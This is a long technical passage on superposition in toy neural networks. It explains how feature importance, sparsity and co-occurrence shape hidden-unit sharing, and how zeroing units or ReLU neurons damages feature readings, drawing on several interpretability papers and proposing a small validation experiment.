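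A more negative bias reduces the false readings, but they still add more error than the extra loss on feature 2's own reading. With a bias of −0.309 on feature 2, the intact network no longer gives a false reading when feature 3 is active alone. Zeroing the unit produces a false reading of 0.25, which adds 0.00625 to the average error. The extra loss on feature 2's own reading adds about 0.00007.

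### Which features share a unit

Two on/off features competing for one hidden unit are enough to show how frequency and importance affect the allocation. Call them a and b, and assume independent activations, weights of 1 or −1, and no biases. Storing them as an antipodal pair costs (I_a + I_b) p_a p_b. Giving the unit to feature a and dropping b costs I_b p_b. Comparing the two costs, feature a should have the unit to itself when

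I_a p_a > I_b (1 − p_a)

High importance and high frequency both make a feature more likely to get its own unit. The probability of feature b cancels out because sharing matters only on inputs where b appears. On those inputs, sharing lowers the loss by I_b if a is absent and raises it by I_a if a is present. In the earlier example, where the common feature is active on a tenth of inputs, the rare feature is worth storing if it has more than a ninth of the common feature's importance. It would need 999 times that importance to displace the common feature from the unit. At 111 times the importance, the two features would contribute equally to the damage but still share the unit.

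When the two features are equally frequent, sharing is best if the ratio of their importances lies between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. This range is 1/9 to 9 at p = 0.1 and 1/99 to 99 at p = 0.01, and it vanishes at p = 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden unit to map when the second feature is dropped, shares the unit or has it alone. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's, and the activation probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. For each setting, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The boundaries between the three outcomes were sharp, and the features shared the unit only when they were sparse. In larger networks, where importance declined steadily across features, superposition started with the less important features and reached the most important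 ones only as sparsity increased.

A feature's frequency has a similar effect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports models with 1,000 features, where the i-th feature's frequency is proportional to 1/i, so the hundredth appears a hundredth as often as the first. More frequent features tended to have longer embeddings in models with 10 to 100 hidden units and various strengths of weight decay (a training penalty or reward for large weights).

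Scherlis and colleagues derive exact thresholds for their quadratic network, in which each hidden unit squares its input. The network has to compute a single number, Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i plays the part of importance. The inputs are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(K − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} G_ij²

where K is the fourth moment, the average of x_i⁴. The sum with v_i measures errors in the features' own coefficients, and the other sum measures interference. A sparse feature must take large values when active to keep its variance at 1, which makes K large and interference relatively cheap. For active values spread uniformly around zero, K = 1.8/p.

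The network should keep giving a feature more of a dimension as long as this lowers the loss by more than giving it to another feature would. At the optimum, one more bit of capacity is therefore worth the same for every feature that shares. The feature dimensionality that follows is

D_i = (K − 1)/(K − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(K − 3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The threshold λ is the same for all features and makes the D_i add up to the number of hidden units. Features with v_i of at least λ get a whole dimension, those below 2λ/(K − 1) get none, and those in between share.

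This holds only if K exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Above 3, each additional fraction of a dimension helps a feature less than the last, so it is better to spread capacity over several features. At 3 or below, spreading has no such benefit, and the best network gives whole dimensions to its most important features and drops the rest. For the uniform values above, sharing can therefore help only when features are active on fewer than 60% of inputs.

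| Activation probability p | Fourth moment K | Importances at which features share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | none |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.77λ to λ |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.12λ to λ |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.01λ to λ |

For six features in three dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the formulas predict that one feature gets its own dimension once it is about 2.3 times as important as each of the others. The network stops representing that feature when its importance falls below about 9% of theirs.

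Shi and colleagues warn against applying this threshold to other models without checking the objective and the input distribution. The quadratic network computes a sum instead of reconstructing every feature, and all its features have the same frequency. The threshold does differ in the ReLU-output model. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that model with six features and three hidden units, a feature could remain in superposition even if it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This didn't happen when there was only one more feature than hidden units.

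### Costly units and cheap units

If important features get their own dimensions while others share, zeroing some units should damage one important feature, and zeroing others should damage several less important ones. Elhage and colleagues considered this arrangement for three features in two dimensions, where the network can give one feature its own dimension and represent the other two as an antipodal pair.

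Suppose a model has two hidden units for four on/off features, each active on 5% of inputs. One feature has importance 20 and the others have importance 1. Each stored feature lies on a single unit, and there are no biases. Storing all four features as two antipodal pairs gives an expected loss of 0.0575. Giving the important feature its own unit, storing two of the others as an antipodal pair on the second unit and dropping the fourth lowers the loss slightly, to 0.055.

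In the better arrangement, zeroing the unit that carries the more heavily weighted feature raises the loss by 1. Zeroing the other unit destroys two readings but raises the loss by only 0.095. Measured by loss, the first unit is about ten times more harmful to zero, although both the number of damaged features and the total lost signal (1 for the first unit, 2 for the second) would rank the second as more harmful.

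This contrast depends on the features lining up with the hidden units. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, zeroing either unit raises the loss by about 0.54, counting only inputs with one active feature. Nearly half of that increase comes from false readings of the important feature when one of the less important ones is active. The two features were at right angles before zeroing. The loss weights these false readings by the important feature's importance, which is 20, so a less important feature can still cause a large increase in loss.

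An activation function in the hidden layer can make features more likely to align with individual hidden units. Elhage and colleagues saw this in networks trained to compute absolute values, where neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature each.

How many low-impact features one unit damages also depends on how the embeddings divide into groups. Scherlis and colleagues note that with many small groups, we can choose axes so that each unit carries only a few features, whereas in one large group every unit carries many. They found one large group in their quadratic network, while the ReLU-output model tends to form small groups such as antipodal pairs. Changing one unit can therefore cause a few large losses or many small ones, even when the number of features per dimension is similar.

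### Features that appear together

So far the features have been independent. When they are not, the change from zeroing depends on which other features accompany feature i. For on/off features, the sum z_i that enters the output ReLU falls on average, over inputs that contain feature i, by

W_ki² + W_ki Σ_{j≠i} W_kj P(j | i)

where P(j | i) is the probability that feature j is active given that feature i is. The sum can be positive or negative. A positive sum means that the companions supported the reading of feature i through unit k, so zeroing takes away more than the feature's own signal. A negative sum means they were interfering, and zeroing removes some of that interference.

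Features in an antipodal pair interfere with each other. Zeroing their shared unit raises each feature's average error by the probability that it is active while its partner is not. This equals the feature's full activation probability if the two never appear together, and 0 if they always do. When they always appear together, the unit always holds 0, so the intact network never recovers either feature and zeroing the unit changes nothing.

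Training therefore tends not to put features that appear together in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues made correlated features by using one random draw to decide whether the features in a set were all zero or all active, and drawing the active values independently. For anticorrelated features, they allowed at most one feature in a set to be active at a time. With two hidden units, the model put anticorrelated features in opposite directions and correlated features at right angles, or close together if there wasn't room. In a larger model with ten hidden units and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were almost orthogonal, even though the layer stored twice as many features as it had units.

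That arrangement protects the intact network from interference, but not necessarily the damaged one. If a unit has nonzero weights for several features in the same set, zeroing it creates overlaps of −W_ki W_kj between features that were orthogonal. Because these features often appear together, they now interfere on many of the inputs where they matter. Independent rare features with the same weights would seldom be active together, so they would seldom interfere.

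A network with fewer hidden units than features can merge two correlated features into one direction. Each feature then has a weight of about 0.71 on that direction, and each reading is half its own value plus half its partner's. If both features are active at 1, the intact network reads 1 for both. Each feature contributes only 0.5 to its own reading, but zeroing a unit along this direction also removes its partner's 0.5, so both readings fall to 0. Elhage and colleagues found that merging increased with how often features were active in a model with three correlated pairs and two hidden units. When the pairs were active on fewer than about 5% of inputs, all six features kept separate directions. When they were active on 25% to 50%, all three pairs had merged.

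For their experiments on real text, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each word is a feature that is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in an input of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. This gave about 1.62 million training inputs and 180,000 for validation. They could then compare how the network processes a word in context with how it processes the same word alone.

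For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was above 0.5 on the validation text but close to 0 when the word was the only active feature. Other words improved the readings of "Beatles" and "Christmas" in 81% of the validation inputs that contained each word. "Christmas" read as only 0.2 on its own, so on an input where it reads as 1, other words such as "December" supply the remaining 0.8. Words such as "barometric" improved the reading of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation input that contained "mbar". When the related words appeared without the word itself, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false readings.

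Prieto and colleagues measured readings rather than the effect of zeroing units, but that effect follows from the formula above. Suppose "Christmas" has a weight of 0.1 on some unit, and ten words that appear with it on a page each have a weight of 0.4. Zeroing the unit removes the word's own signal of 0.01 and the support of 0.4 it gets from the other ten. Ranking by W_ki² would make "Christmas" look almost unharmed, even though it loses a large part of its reading on that page. On a page without those words, it would lose only 0.01.

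How much the network relies on such support depends on its width and training. In a smaller experiment with 12 features that co-occurred in a cycle, like the months of the year, networks with fewer than six hidden units arranged the embeddings in a circle that used the correlations. Networks with six to ten units arranged them in antipodal pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. In the 10,000-word experiment, related words clustered clearly at 200 hidden units and less clearly at 800, but weight decay brought the clusters back.

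One network can also use different mechanisms for different words. In a model with 800 hidden units, the 522 most frequent words reached an R² of 0.5 with a linear readout, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. The network read the remaining words poorly, but many of their embeddings still lay near those of related words. An embedding near related words therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate readout that zeroing a unit could destroy.

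Co-occurrence also affects how well we can predict the arrangement without inspecting the weights. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trains ten networks for each setting, differing only in their random starting point, and correlates the cosines between class vectors across all 45 pairs of networks. The settings range in size from 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 90 classes in 30.

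| Correlations in the input | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Within pairs | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Across all features | 0.80 to 0.92 |

When features are independent, chance largely determines which of them end up close together. Strong correlations make the arrangement much more repeatable, so data statistics can help predict which features interfere with each other, but not which features a given hidden unit carries.

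## Zeroing a neuron that has its own activation function

The ReLU-output model works equally well however we rotate its hidden layer, but this is no longer true if that layer has an activation function. Suppose two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, which a ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees first, the sums become 1.41 and 0, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the rotated network computes a different function.

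Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. Zeroing a neuron in this basis damages a definite set of features, though the neuron may not represent just one feature. We can still renumber the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, without changing the network's function or the damage from zeroing a given neuron.

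### The damage rule

Write V_kj for the weight from feature j to neuron k, and U_ik for the weight from neuron k to output i. (V stood for readout directions earlier; from here on it means input weights.) Neuron k then holds

h_k = ReLU(Σ_j V_kj x_j)

and zeroing it changes the sum z_i at output i by

−U_ik ReLU(Σ_j V_kj x_j)

Zeroing the neuron does nothing on inputs where it is off. When it is on, the input weights determine how much activity we remove, and the output weights determine which readings change. A neuron can respond strongly to one feature and damage the reading of another, so we have to examine the two sets of weights separately.

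With a linear hidden layer, zeroing unit k subtracts the same products U_ik V_kj from the overlap matrix on every input. With a ReLU, it removes them only on inputs that turn the neuron on. If feature j is the only one active, the neuron turns on when x_j has the same sign as the weight V_kj. When several features are active, their combined input determines whether the neuron is on. For example, a neuron with input weights 1 and −1 for features 1 and 2 is on when feature 1 is active alone at 0.6, but off if feature 2 is also active at 0.9. Zeroing the neuron in the second case changes nothing, even though feature 1 is present.

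The lost signal comes from the products in which the input and output belong to the same feature. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call U_ik V_ki the neuron's contribution to feature i. This measure leaves out the effect of any other feature j on output i, which can be most of the damage.

The effect of a shift also depends on whether we apply it before or after the ReLU. Adding δ after the ReLU changes z_i by δU_ik on every input. Adding δ before the ReLU has no effect if the neuron stays off. For example, if the weighted sum is −0.3, a shift of 0.2 before the ReLU changes nothing, but a shift of 0.5 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 0.2.

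### A hidden ReLU that does no useful work

The simplest model with such neurons adds a ReLU to the hidden layer of the original model and keeps the same weights for input and output:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The features are still between 0 and 1, so a feature with a negative weight on a neuron can't turn that neuron on by itself. With weights 1 and −1, the neuron stays at 0 when only feature 2 is present, so one neuron can no longer represent an antipodal pair. The negative weight can still lower the reading of feature 2 when feature 1 is active, and zeroing the neuron removes this effect.

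Elhage and colleagues trained small versions with 10 features, 5 neurons and importance 0.75^i. The models were hard to optimise, so the team trained 1,000 at each sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. As the features became sparser, the neurons went from representing one feature each to a few, and then more. Some models contained both neurons that represented one feature and neurons that represented several. Each feature typically corresponded to a specific set of neurons.

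The task is only to reproduce the input, so the hidden ReLU restricts the network without helping it. If the neurons have biases, training makes all the biases positive, which keeps the neurons on and makes them behave linearly. Without biases, a model with enough features simulates a bias by averaging over many features. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness of the model.

The workaround also changes the damage. A neuron with a bias of 2 outputs 2 even on an empty input, and the rest of the network has adjusted to that constant. Suppose the neuron has a weight of −0.5 for some feature, and that feature's output sum is −0.1 on an empty input. Zeroing the neuron raises the sum by 1, so the network outputs 0.9 for a feature that is absent. The lost signal W_ki², which is 0.25, does not reflect this error. Setting the neuron to 2 rather than 0 would avoid it.

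### Neurons that compute absolute values

To make the hidden ReLU useful, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Active features now take values between −1 and 1, and the input and output weights are separate:

h = ReLU(Vx)

y = ReLU(Uh + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing |x| for one feature takes two neurons if features don't share neurons. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution in training, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

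If we zero the positive-side neuron, the output for x = −0.8 is still 0.8, but the output for x = 0.8 is 0. The squared error is x² for positive values and 0 for negative ones. Half of the active values are positive, and the average of x² among them is 1/3, so the error when active is

1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

Losing half the signal does less harm in a linear hidden layer. If a feature has equal weights on two linear units, zeroing one of them halves every reading. The squared error is x²/4, which averages 1/12 when the feature is active. The neurons split the same signal by sign, so zeroing one erases half of the readings and leaves the rest intact.

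*Toy Models of Superposition* also describes a larger experiment with 40 neurons and 100 features, where feature i had importance 0.8^i. Without sharing neurons, the network could represent only 20 features, though the other 80 have just 1.2% of the total importance. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When they were sparse enough, the neurons shared features. At intermediate sparsities, some neurons were highly polysemantic while many others represented one feature. These single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features, so zeroing one of them mainly damages a single important output.

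Many neurons had a large input weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the primary feature, so looking only at the inputs that cause them would miss the neuron's effect on secondary features. A secondary feature with an input weight of 0.2 and an output weight of 5 still gets a full signal of 0.2 × 5 = 1 from the neuron, so zeroing the neuron destroys that side of the feature as thoroughly as it would the primary one.

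### Asymmetric superposition and inhibition

In one of the trained absolute-value networks, features shared only a few neurons, and Elhage and colleagues traced how those neurons worked. In ordinary sharing, a neuron might have input weights 1 and −1 for two features and an output weight of 1 to each. It then responds to positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2, and when either feature activates it, it adds as much to the other feature's output as to the correct one.

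Instead, the network used what they call asymmetric superposition. In their illustration, the shared neuron has input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. When feature 1 is 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to output 1, which is correct, and 4 to output 2, which should be 0. When feature 2 is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds 1 to output 2 and only 0.25 to output 1. Output 1 therefore receives less interference than output 2. In general, input weights a and −b with output weights 1/a and 1/b produce interference of a/b in one direction and b/a in the other. Their product is always 1, so reducing interference in one direction increases it in the other.

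A separate neuron inhibits output 2 when feature 1 would otherwise cause the large false reading. It pushes output 2's sum below zero, so the output ReLU sets it to zero. In an illustrative example, this inhibiting neuron has an input weight of 1 for feature 1 and an output weight of −5 to output 2. The example has no biases, and separate neurons handle the negative side of feature 1 and the positive side of feature 2.

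| Active feature | Correct outputs | Intact network | Shared neuron at zero | Inhibiting neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| Feature 1 at −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Feature 2 at 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Feature 2 at −1 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 1 |

Zeroing the inhibiting neuron produces a false reading of 4, although no true output can exceed 1. This adds an average squared error of 16/6, or about 2.67, when feature 1 is active. Zeroing the shared neuron destroys one side of each feature, which adds 1/6 per feature, minus a small amount because the false reading of 0.25 disappears. If the features are equally frequent and important, zeroing the inhibiting neuron is about eight times as harmful, counting inputs with one active feature. It remains more harmful unless feature 1 is more than 16 times as important as feature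 2.

By Braun and colleagues' definition, the inhibiting neuron's contribution is zero for both features, because it responds to feature 1 and affects only output 2. Its activations are also misleading, because they would suggest that it represents feature 1, but zeroing the neuron leaves the reading of feature 1 intact.

The damage also depends on what else we zero. If we zero both neurons, the false reading of 4 never arises, and the errors are the same as when we zero the shared neuron alone. Inhibition can also cause errors in the intact network. When feature 1 is 0.2 and feature 2 is 1, the inhibiting neuron lowers output 2 from 1 to 0, so zeroing that neuron corrects the error.

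Shi and colleagues note that this mechanism is established only in the toy network that Elhage's team inspected. Even there, it doesn't account for a few small weights, which the team believes act as biases that apply only on certain inputs.

### The dispute over compressed computation

The absolute-value networks show that neurons can share computations, but researchers disagreed about whether neurons do so in another well-known toy model. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse features. A residual connection adds the input to what the neurons compute, so the neurons should only have to supply the 100 ReLU functions. Each feature has a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space.

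A network whose features don't share neurons could give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When active, an ignored feature has an error of 1/6, the same as an absolute-value feature that has lost its positive-side neuron. The average error over all 100 features is then 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline and treated all 100 features roughly alike, but its outputs were too low. For an input of 1, a typical output was about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

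Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions aren't exactly orthogonal. They typically overlap by about 0.03 in either direction, so the residual connection leaks a little of each feature into every other output. The neurons have to correct this leakage, which makes their real target

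ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a mixing matrix that contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. With random mixing matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. A network trained with mixing returned to the baseline loss as soon as it was fine-tuned without mixing. The neurons' read and write directions also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M has positive eigenvalues.

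A small example shows how mixing can lower the loss. Suppose there are two features and one neuron, with mixing entries of 0.5, far larger than in the real model. When feature 1 is active at 1, the target is (1, 0.5), and when feature 2 is active at 1, it is (0.5, 1). A neuron that responds equally to both features and outputs (0.75, 0.75) has a squared error of 0.125 on each. For feature values of −1, the targets are (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0), the neuron is off, and the error is 0.25 each. The four errors add up to 0.75, while the best possible total without mixing is 1.

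Sharing can't help without mixing for an algebraic reason too. When a single positive feature is active, the network's outputs are the feature's value times a column of UV⁺, where V⁺ is V with its negative entries set to 0. For the outputs to be correct, this 100-by-100 matrix would have to equal the identity matrix, but with 50 neurons its rank is at most 50. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which gives the best low-rank approximation of a matrix, the squared differences then add up to at least 50. On such inputs, the average loss for any arrangement of 50 neurons is therefore at least 0.0833, the same as the baseline's. The argument depends on the network having no output ReLU to remove false readings. The absolute-value model has one, so it can gain from sharing under squared error.

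Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, which favors many small errors over a few large ones. Suppose one neuron serves two features equally, so that setting either feature to 1 gives outputs of 0.5 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 per feature, or 1 for both, the same total as when the neuron serves one feature and ignores the other. With fourth powers, the total is 0.25 when the neuron serves both features and still 1 when it ignores one.

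Under squared error, their network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. With error exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, its error was about the same on all 100. Across ten random seeds, the standard deviation of the features' errors was about 3% to 5% of the mean for these exponents, compared with almost 100% for squared error. Under the fourth-power loss, the best solution without sharing had about 26 times the trained network's loss.

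Each feature in the fourth-power network turns on its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Input weights average 0.34 within a feature's set and −0.02 outside it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the hidden values that one feature produces onto the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size. In every pair, the second feature then had the largest output. Replacing the weights with three numbers (one for input weights inside the sets, one for those outside, and a scale for the output weights) raised the loss by only about 13%.

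The results of the two papers are compatible, despite their contradictory-sounding titles, because they concern different losses. The evidence against sharing in the original model is less thorough in one respect: Shi and colleagues point out that its curves come from single runs without error bars. The rank argument independently supports the same conclusion. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so they don't come from wholly separate groups.

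Sharing in the fourth-power network also increases the total squared error. Shi and colleagues report that the network's average reading for an active feature is about 0.81 of the correct value. A matrix of rank 50 with 0.81 everywhere on its diagonal must have large off-diagonal entries, and its squared errors sum to at least 69, compared with 50 for the solution without sharing. The network reads every feature fairly well when it is present, but each active feature causes false readings across the other outputs, with a root mean square of at least 0.08 times that feature's value.

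### What the dispute changes in a damage prediction

The damage rule holds for all of these networks because it uses only the weights and the input. But we can't infer how many features are damaged by zeroing a neuron just from knowing that a network has twice as many features as neurons. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same clean task with different losses, respond very differently when we zero a neuron.

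| | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Features served | 50 | 100 |
| Features that use a given neuron | 1 | 10 to 12 |
| Reading of a feature at 1, intact | 1 | about 0.81 |
| Same reading with one of its neurons at zero | 0 | about 0.66 |

The readings after zeroing are calculated from the reported weights, not measured in an experiment. The figure of 0.66 assumes that a feature's neurons contribute equally, which is only approximately true because the input weights within a set vary by about 0.06 around their mean of 0.34. The output weights closely resemble the input weights, so the signal lost by zeroing a neuron is roughly proportional to its squared input weight. Zeroing a neuron with an input weight of 0.40 therefore removes about twice as much signal as zeroing one with a weight of 0.28.

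In the squared-error network, zeroing a neuron removes one feature's positive readings, and the 50 ignored features have no readings to remove. In the fourth-power network, about 11 features each lose around a fifth of their reading, and the correct feature should usually still have the largest output. Zeroing also removes false readings that these features caused in each other through the neuron. But where the neuron's output weights are negative, it was cancelling false readings, so these increase.

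In the original model, the measured damage also depends on which target we use. In the two-feature example, zeroing the neuron when feature 1 is active at 1 raises the squared error by 1.125 against the mixed target (1, 0.5), but by 0.375 against the clean target (1, 0). The clean target is the right one for testing whether the network still computes ReLU functions, even though training used the mixed one.

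In some tasks, the damage spreads even further. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies networks that compute the logical AND of pairs of features, rather than the model its title suggests. Each output combines many neurons, so zeroing one neuron should slightly change many outputs. Training with the first layer frozen at random weights gave a similar pattern of output weights, so the spread can arise without the network learning which features to assign to which neurons.

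## Testing the prediction in a trained toy model

The damage figures so far have been calculated rather than measured. No published study appears to have zeroed each hidden unit of a trained toy model in turn and checked the damage to every feature against a prediction from the weights. The test is small enough to run on a laptop, and several published experiments cover parts of it.

Subtracting r_k r_kᵀ from the overlap matrix reproduces the damaged network exactly, so this part of the calculation needs no test, and any difference beyond rounding error means there is a mistake in the code. The test is needed to find out how accurate simpler predictions are.

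| Prediction for feature i when unit k is zeroed | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, ‖W_i‖²/m | The length of the feature's embedding | Which unit is zeroed |
| Lost signal, W_ki² | The unit's weight for the feature | Biases, false readings, other active features |
| One feature at a time | All weights, biases and activation probabilities | Inputs with several active features |
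| Full calculation | All weights, biases and the inputs themselves | Nothing |

### Training the network

A convenient toy model has 32 features and 8 hidden units, with sparsity 0.95 and importance 0.9^i for feature i. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses these settings and reports that the trained network stores 22 features and drops the 10 least important, so the test covers both features that should be damaged and features that should not. A reasonable starting point for training is 15,000 steps with batches of 512 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, which Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used for similar networks in *Hidden, Not Deleted*.

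It helps to train about ten copies from different random starting weights and keep the one with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues found this necessary for clean results in models with two hidden units, which were much harder to optimise than even those with three.

Next, we list each feature's squared length ‖W_i‖² and dimensionality D_i. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* warns that a dropped feature and a well-stored one can have the same D_i. This happens because its formula doesn't rescale W_i to length 1 in the denominator. With the original definition, a feature whose embedding is close to zero also has a D_i close to zero. In the paper's most crowded network, which has 160 features in 20 units, the mean squared length is 1.40, but the paper's formula gives a D_i of about 0.08 for every feature, below its cutoff of 0.1 for possibly dropped features. The original definition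 gives about 0.11. This network still loses a total signal of about 11 for each unit we zero.

### Predicting and measuring the damage

For each hidden unit k, compute the reduced overlaps G'_ij = G_ij − W_ki W_kj. Then predict two errors for each feature i, averaging over values of x between 0 and 1:

Error when active = average of (x − ReLU(G'_ii x + b_i))²

Error from false readings = Σ_{j≠i} p_j × average of ReLU(G'_ij x + b_i)²

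Subtracting the same quantities for the intact network gives two tables, each with 8 rows for the units and 32 columns for the features. Multiplying the first table's entries by p_i and adding the corresponding entries from the second gives the predicted rise in average error.

For a feature with an embedding of length 1, no bias and no other active features, zeroing unit k removes a fraction W_ki² of the signal and produces an error when active of W_ki⁴/3. With a weight of 0.5, the feature loses 25% of its signal and the error rises by 0.02. With a weight of 0.9, it loses 81% and the error rises by 0.22. Lost signal and measured error should therefore rank the units similarly, but their relationship won't be linear.

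The test measures damage on 100,000 new inputs, about 5,000 of which contain any given feature. It runs the intact network and each damaged version on the same inputs, so most of the sampling noise cancels. It records each feature's squared error over all inputs, over inputs that contain the feature, and over inputs that don't. The last of these measures false readings.

### Controls for length and orientation

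Dropped features lose nothing at any unit, which can inflate the correlation between predicted and measured damage. If the 22 stored embeddings have length 1 and random orientations, the guess from length alone has a correlation of about 0.43 with the lost signal across the whole table, only because it separates stored features from dropped ones. A prediction from the unit's weights should do much better. It should also work within a single column of the table, where the guess from length is the same for all eight units.

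The other control is to rotate the hidden layer by replacing W with OW, where O is a random 8-by-8 rotation matrix. The loss should stay the same up to rounding error, but the damage table should change. Predictions from the new W should match the new table, but predictions from embedding lengths, D_i or the overlap matrix can't account for the change because rotation leaves those quantities the same. We can also choose O so that one unit lies along feature i. Zeroing that unit should then remove a total signal of ‖W_i‖²/D_i.

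We can run as many of these tests as we like on one trained model, but they all share the same arrangement of embeddings. The control works only for the ReLU-output model, whose hidden layer has no activation function.

### Why a prediction can miss

Biases are the easiest cause to spot because they change the plot of a feature's reading against its value when no other feature is active. Without a bias, the damaged network gives a straight line from the origin with slope G_ii − W_ki². With a negative bias, the reading stays at 0 until the value exceeds |b_i|/(G_ii − W_ki²). Some signal may therefore remain when the reading is 0, so it helps to record the sum z_i as well.

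Samanta and colleagues showed that a bias can hide a feature from a network's output. They trained networks to stop outputting a feature while keeping the hidden layer fixed, then restored only that feature's original output bias. They scored how well the output separated inputs with the feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring the bias raised the average score across 100 networks from 0.505 to 0.815.

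The change is harder to predict for inputs with several active features. At the suggested settings, about two thirds of the inputs that contain a given stored feature also contain another one. The change in z_i depends on h_k, which includes contributions from all the active features. If the 22 stored embeddings have length 1 and the units share them evenly, a typical weight is about 0.35, so an active feature adds about 0.18 to the unit on average. The contributions of the other features vary by about as much, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Sorting the test inputs by the number of active features can show whether this explains a miss. If it does, the one-feature prediction should fit inputs with a single active feature and get worse as the number rises.

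Poor training doesn't affect predictions calculated from the weights, because the formulas hold for any weights. But it undermines predictions based on sparsity and importance, such as the expectation that five features in two dimensions will form a regular pentagon.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a case of undertraining. A network with 20 features and 20 hidden units has room for every feature, so none should have to share a dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features seemed to share dimensions at sparsity 0.95, and about 82% at sparsity 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. Anyone running the test can check for undertraining by training a version with as many units as features.

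A flat loss curve is not a reliable sign that training has finished. Elhage and colleagues saw the dimensionalities of some features jump during training, with a sudden drop in the loss each time.

If some of the ten copies end with a higher loss and different values of D_i than the others, they have probably reached a local minimum, such as two antipodal pairs and a dropped feature where a pentagon would give a lower loss. We can still correctly predict the damage in such a copy from its own weights.

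### Removing a direction

In the closest formal experiment, Samanta and colleagues removed a feature's direction from the hidden layer, which does the same damage as zeroing a unit aligned with that feature. Their model had 16 features and 4 hidden units, and each feature was active on a tenth of inputs. They fixed the embeddings of features A and B in exactly opposite directions and trained separate readout weights. Based on the geometry, removing B's direction should also erase A.

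| Average over 30 networks | Intact | B's direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Error of B when active | 0.141 | 0.386 |
| Average error of A | 0.0203 | 0.0457 |
| Average error of the 15 features other than B | 0.0228 | 0.0276 |

The prediction holds for A. The damaged network does no better on A than a network that always outputs 0 for it, which would have an average error of about 0.041. The average errors of the other 14 features also rise, by about 0.003 each. Each rise is roughly an eighth of the rise for A, but together they account for nearly two thirds of the error added on features other than B.

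Samanta and colleagues stress that the cos²θ rule describes the hidden layer, not the error. The figures above cover only exactly opposite directions, so they can't show how closely damage follows the angle.

The experimenters also set the embeddings of A and B in opposite directions. In a separate set of 1,200 runs, with various sizes and sparsities, they let training determine the embeddings. The cosine between A and B ended below −0.9 in 5% of runs when the two features were independent, and in 48% when they never appeared together. Even when the features never appeared together, there was only about a 50% chance that removing B would erase A.

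### Deleting single connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat each entry of the overlap matrix as a connection between two features. The intended connections run from each feature to its own output, and the others are interference. They trained a network to represent 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, in 20 dimensions, and stopped training early because the result looked more like a real language model. They measured how much the loss changed after deleting each connection individually.

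A second network, trained from a different random seed, also had clearly positive intended weights, but its interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. In fully trained networks, the intended weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights were more structured but still didn't match.

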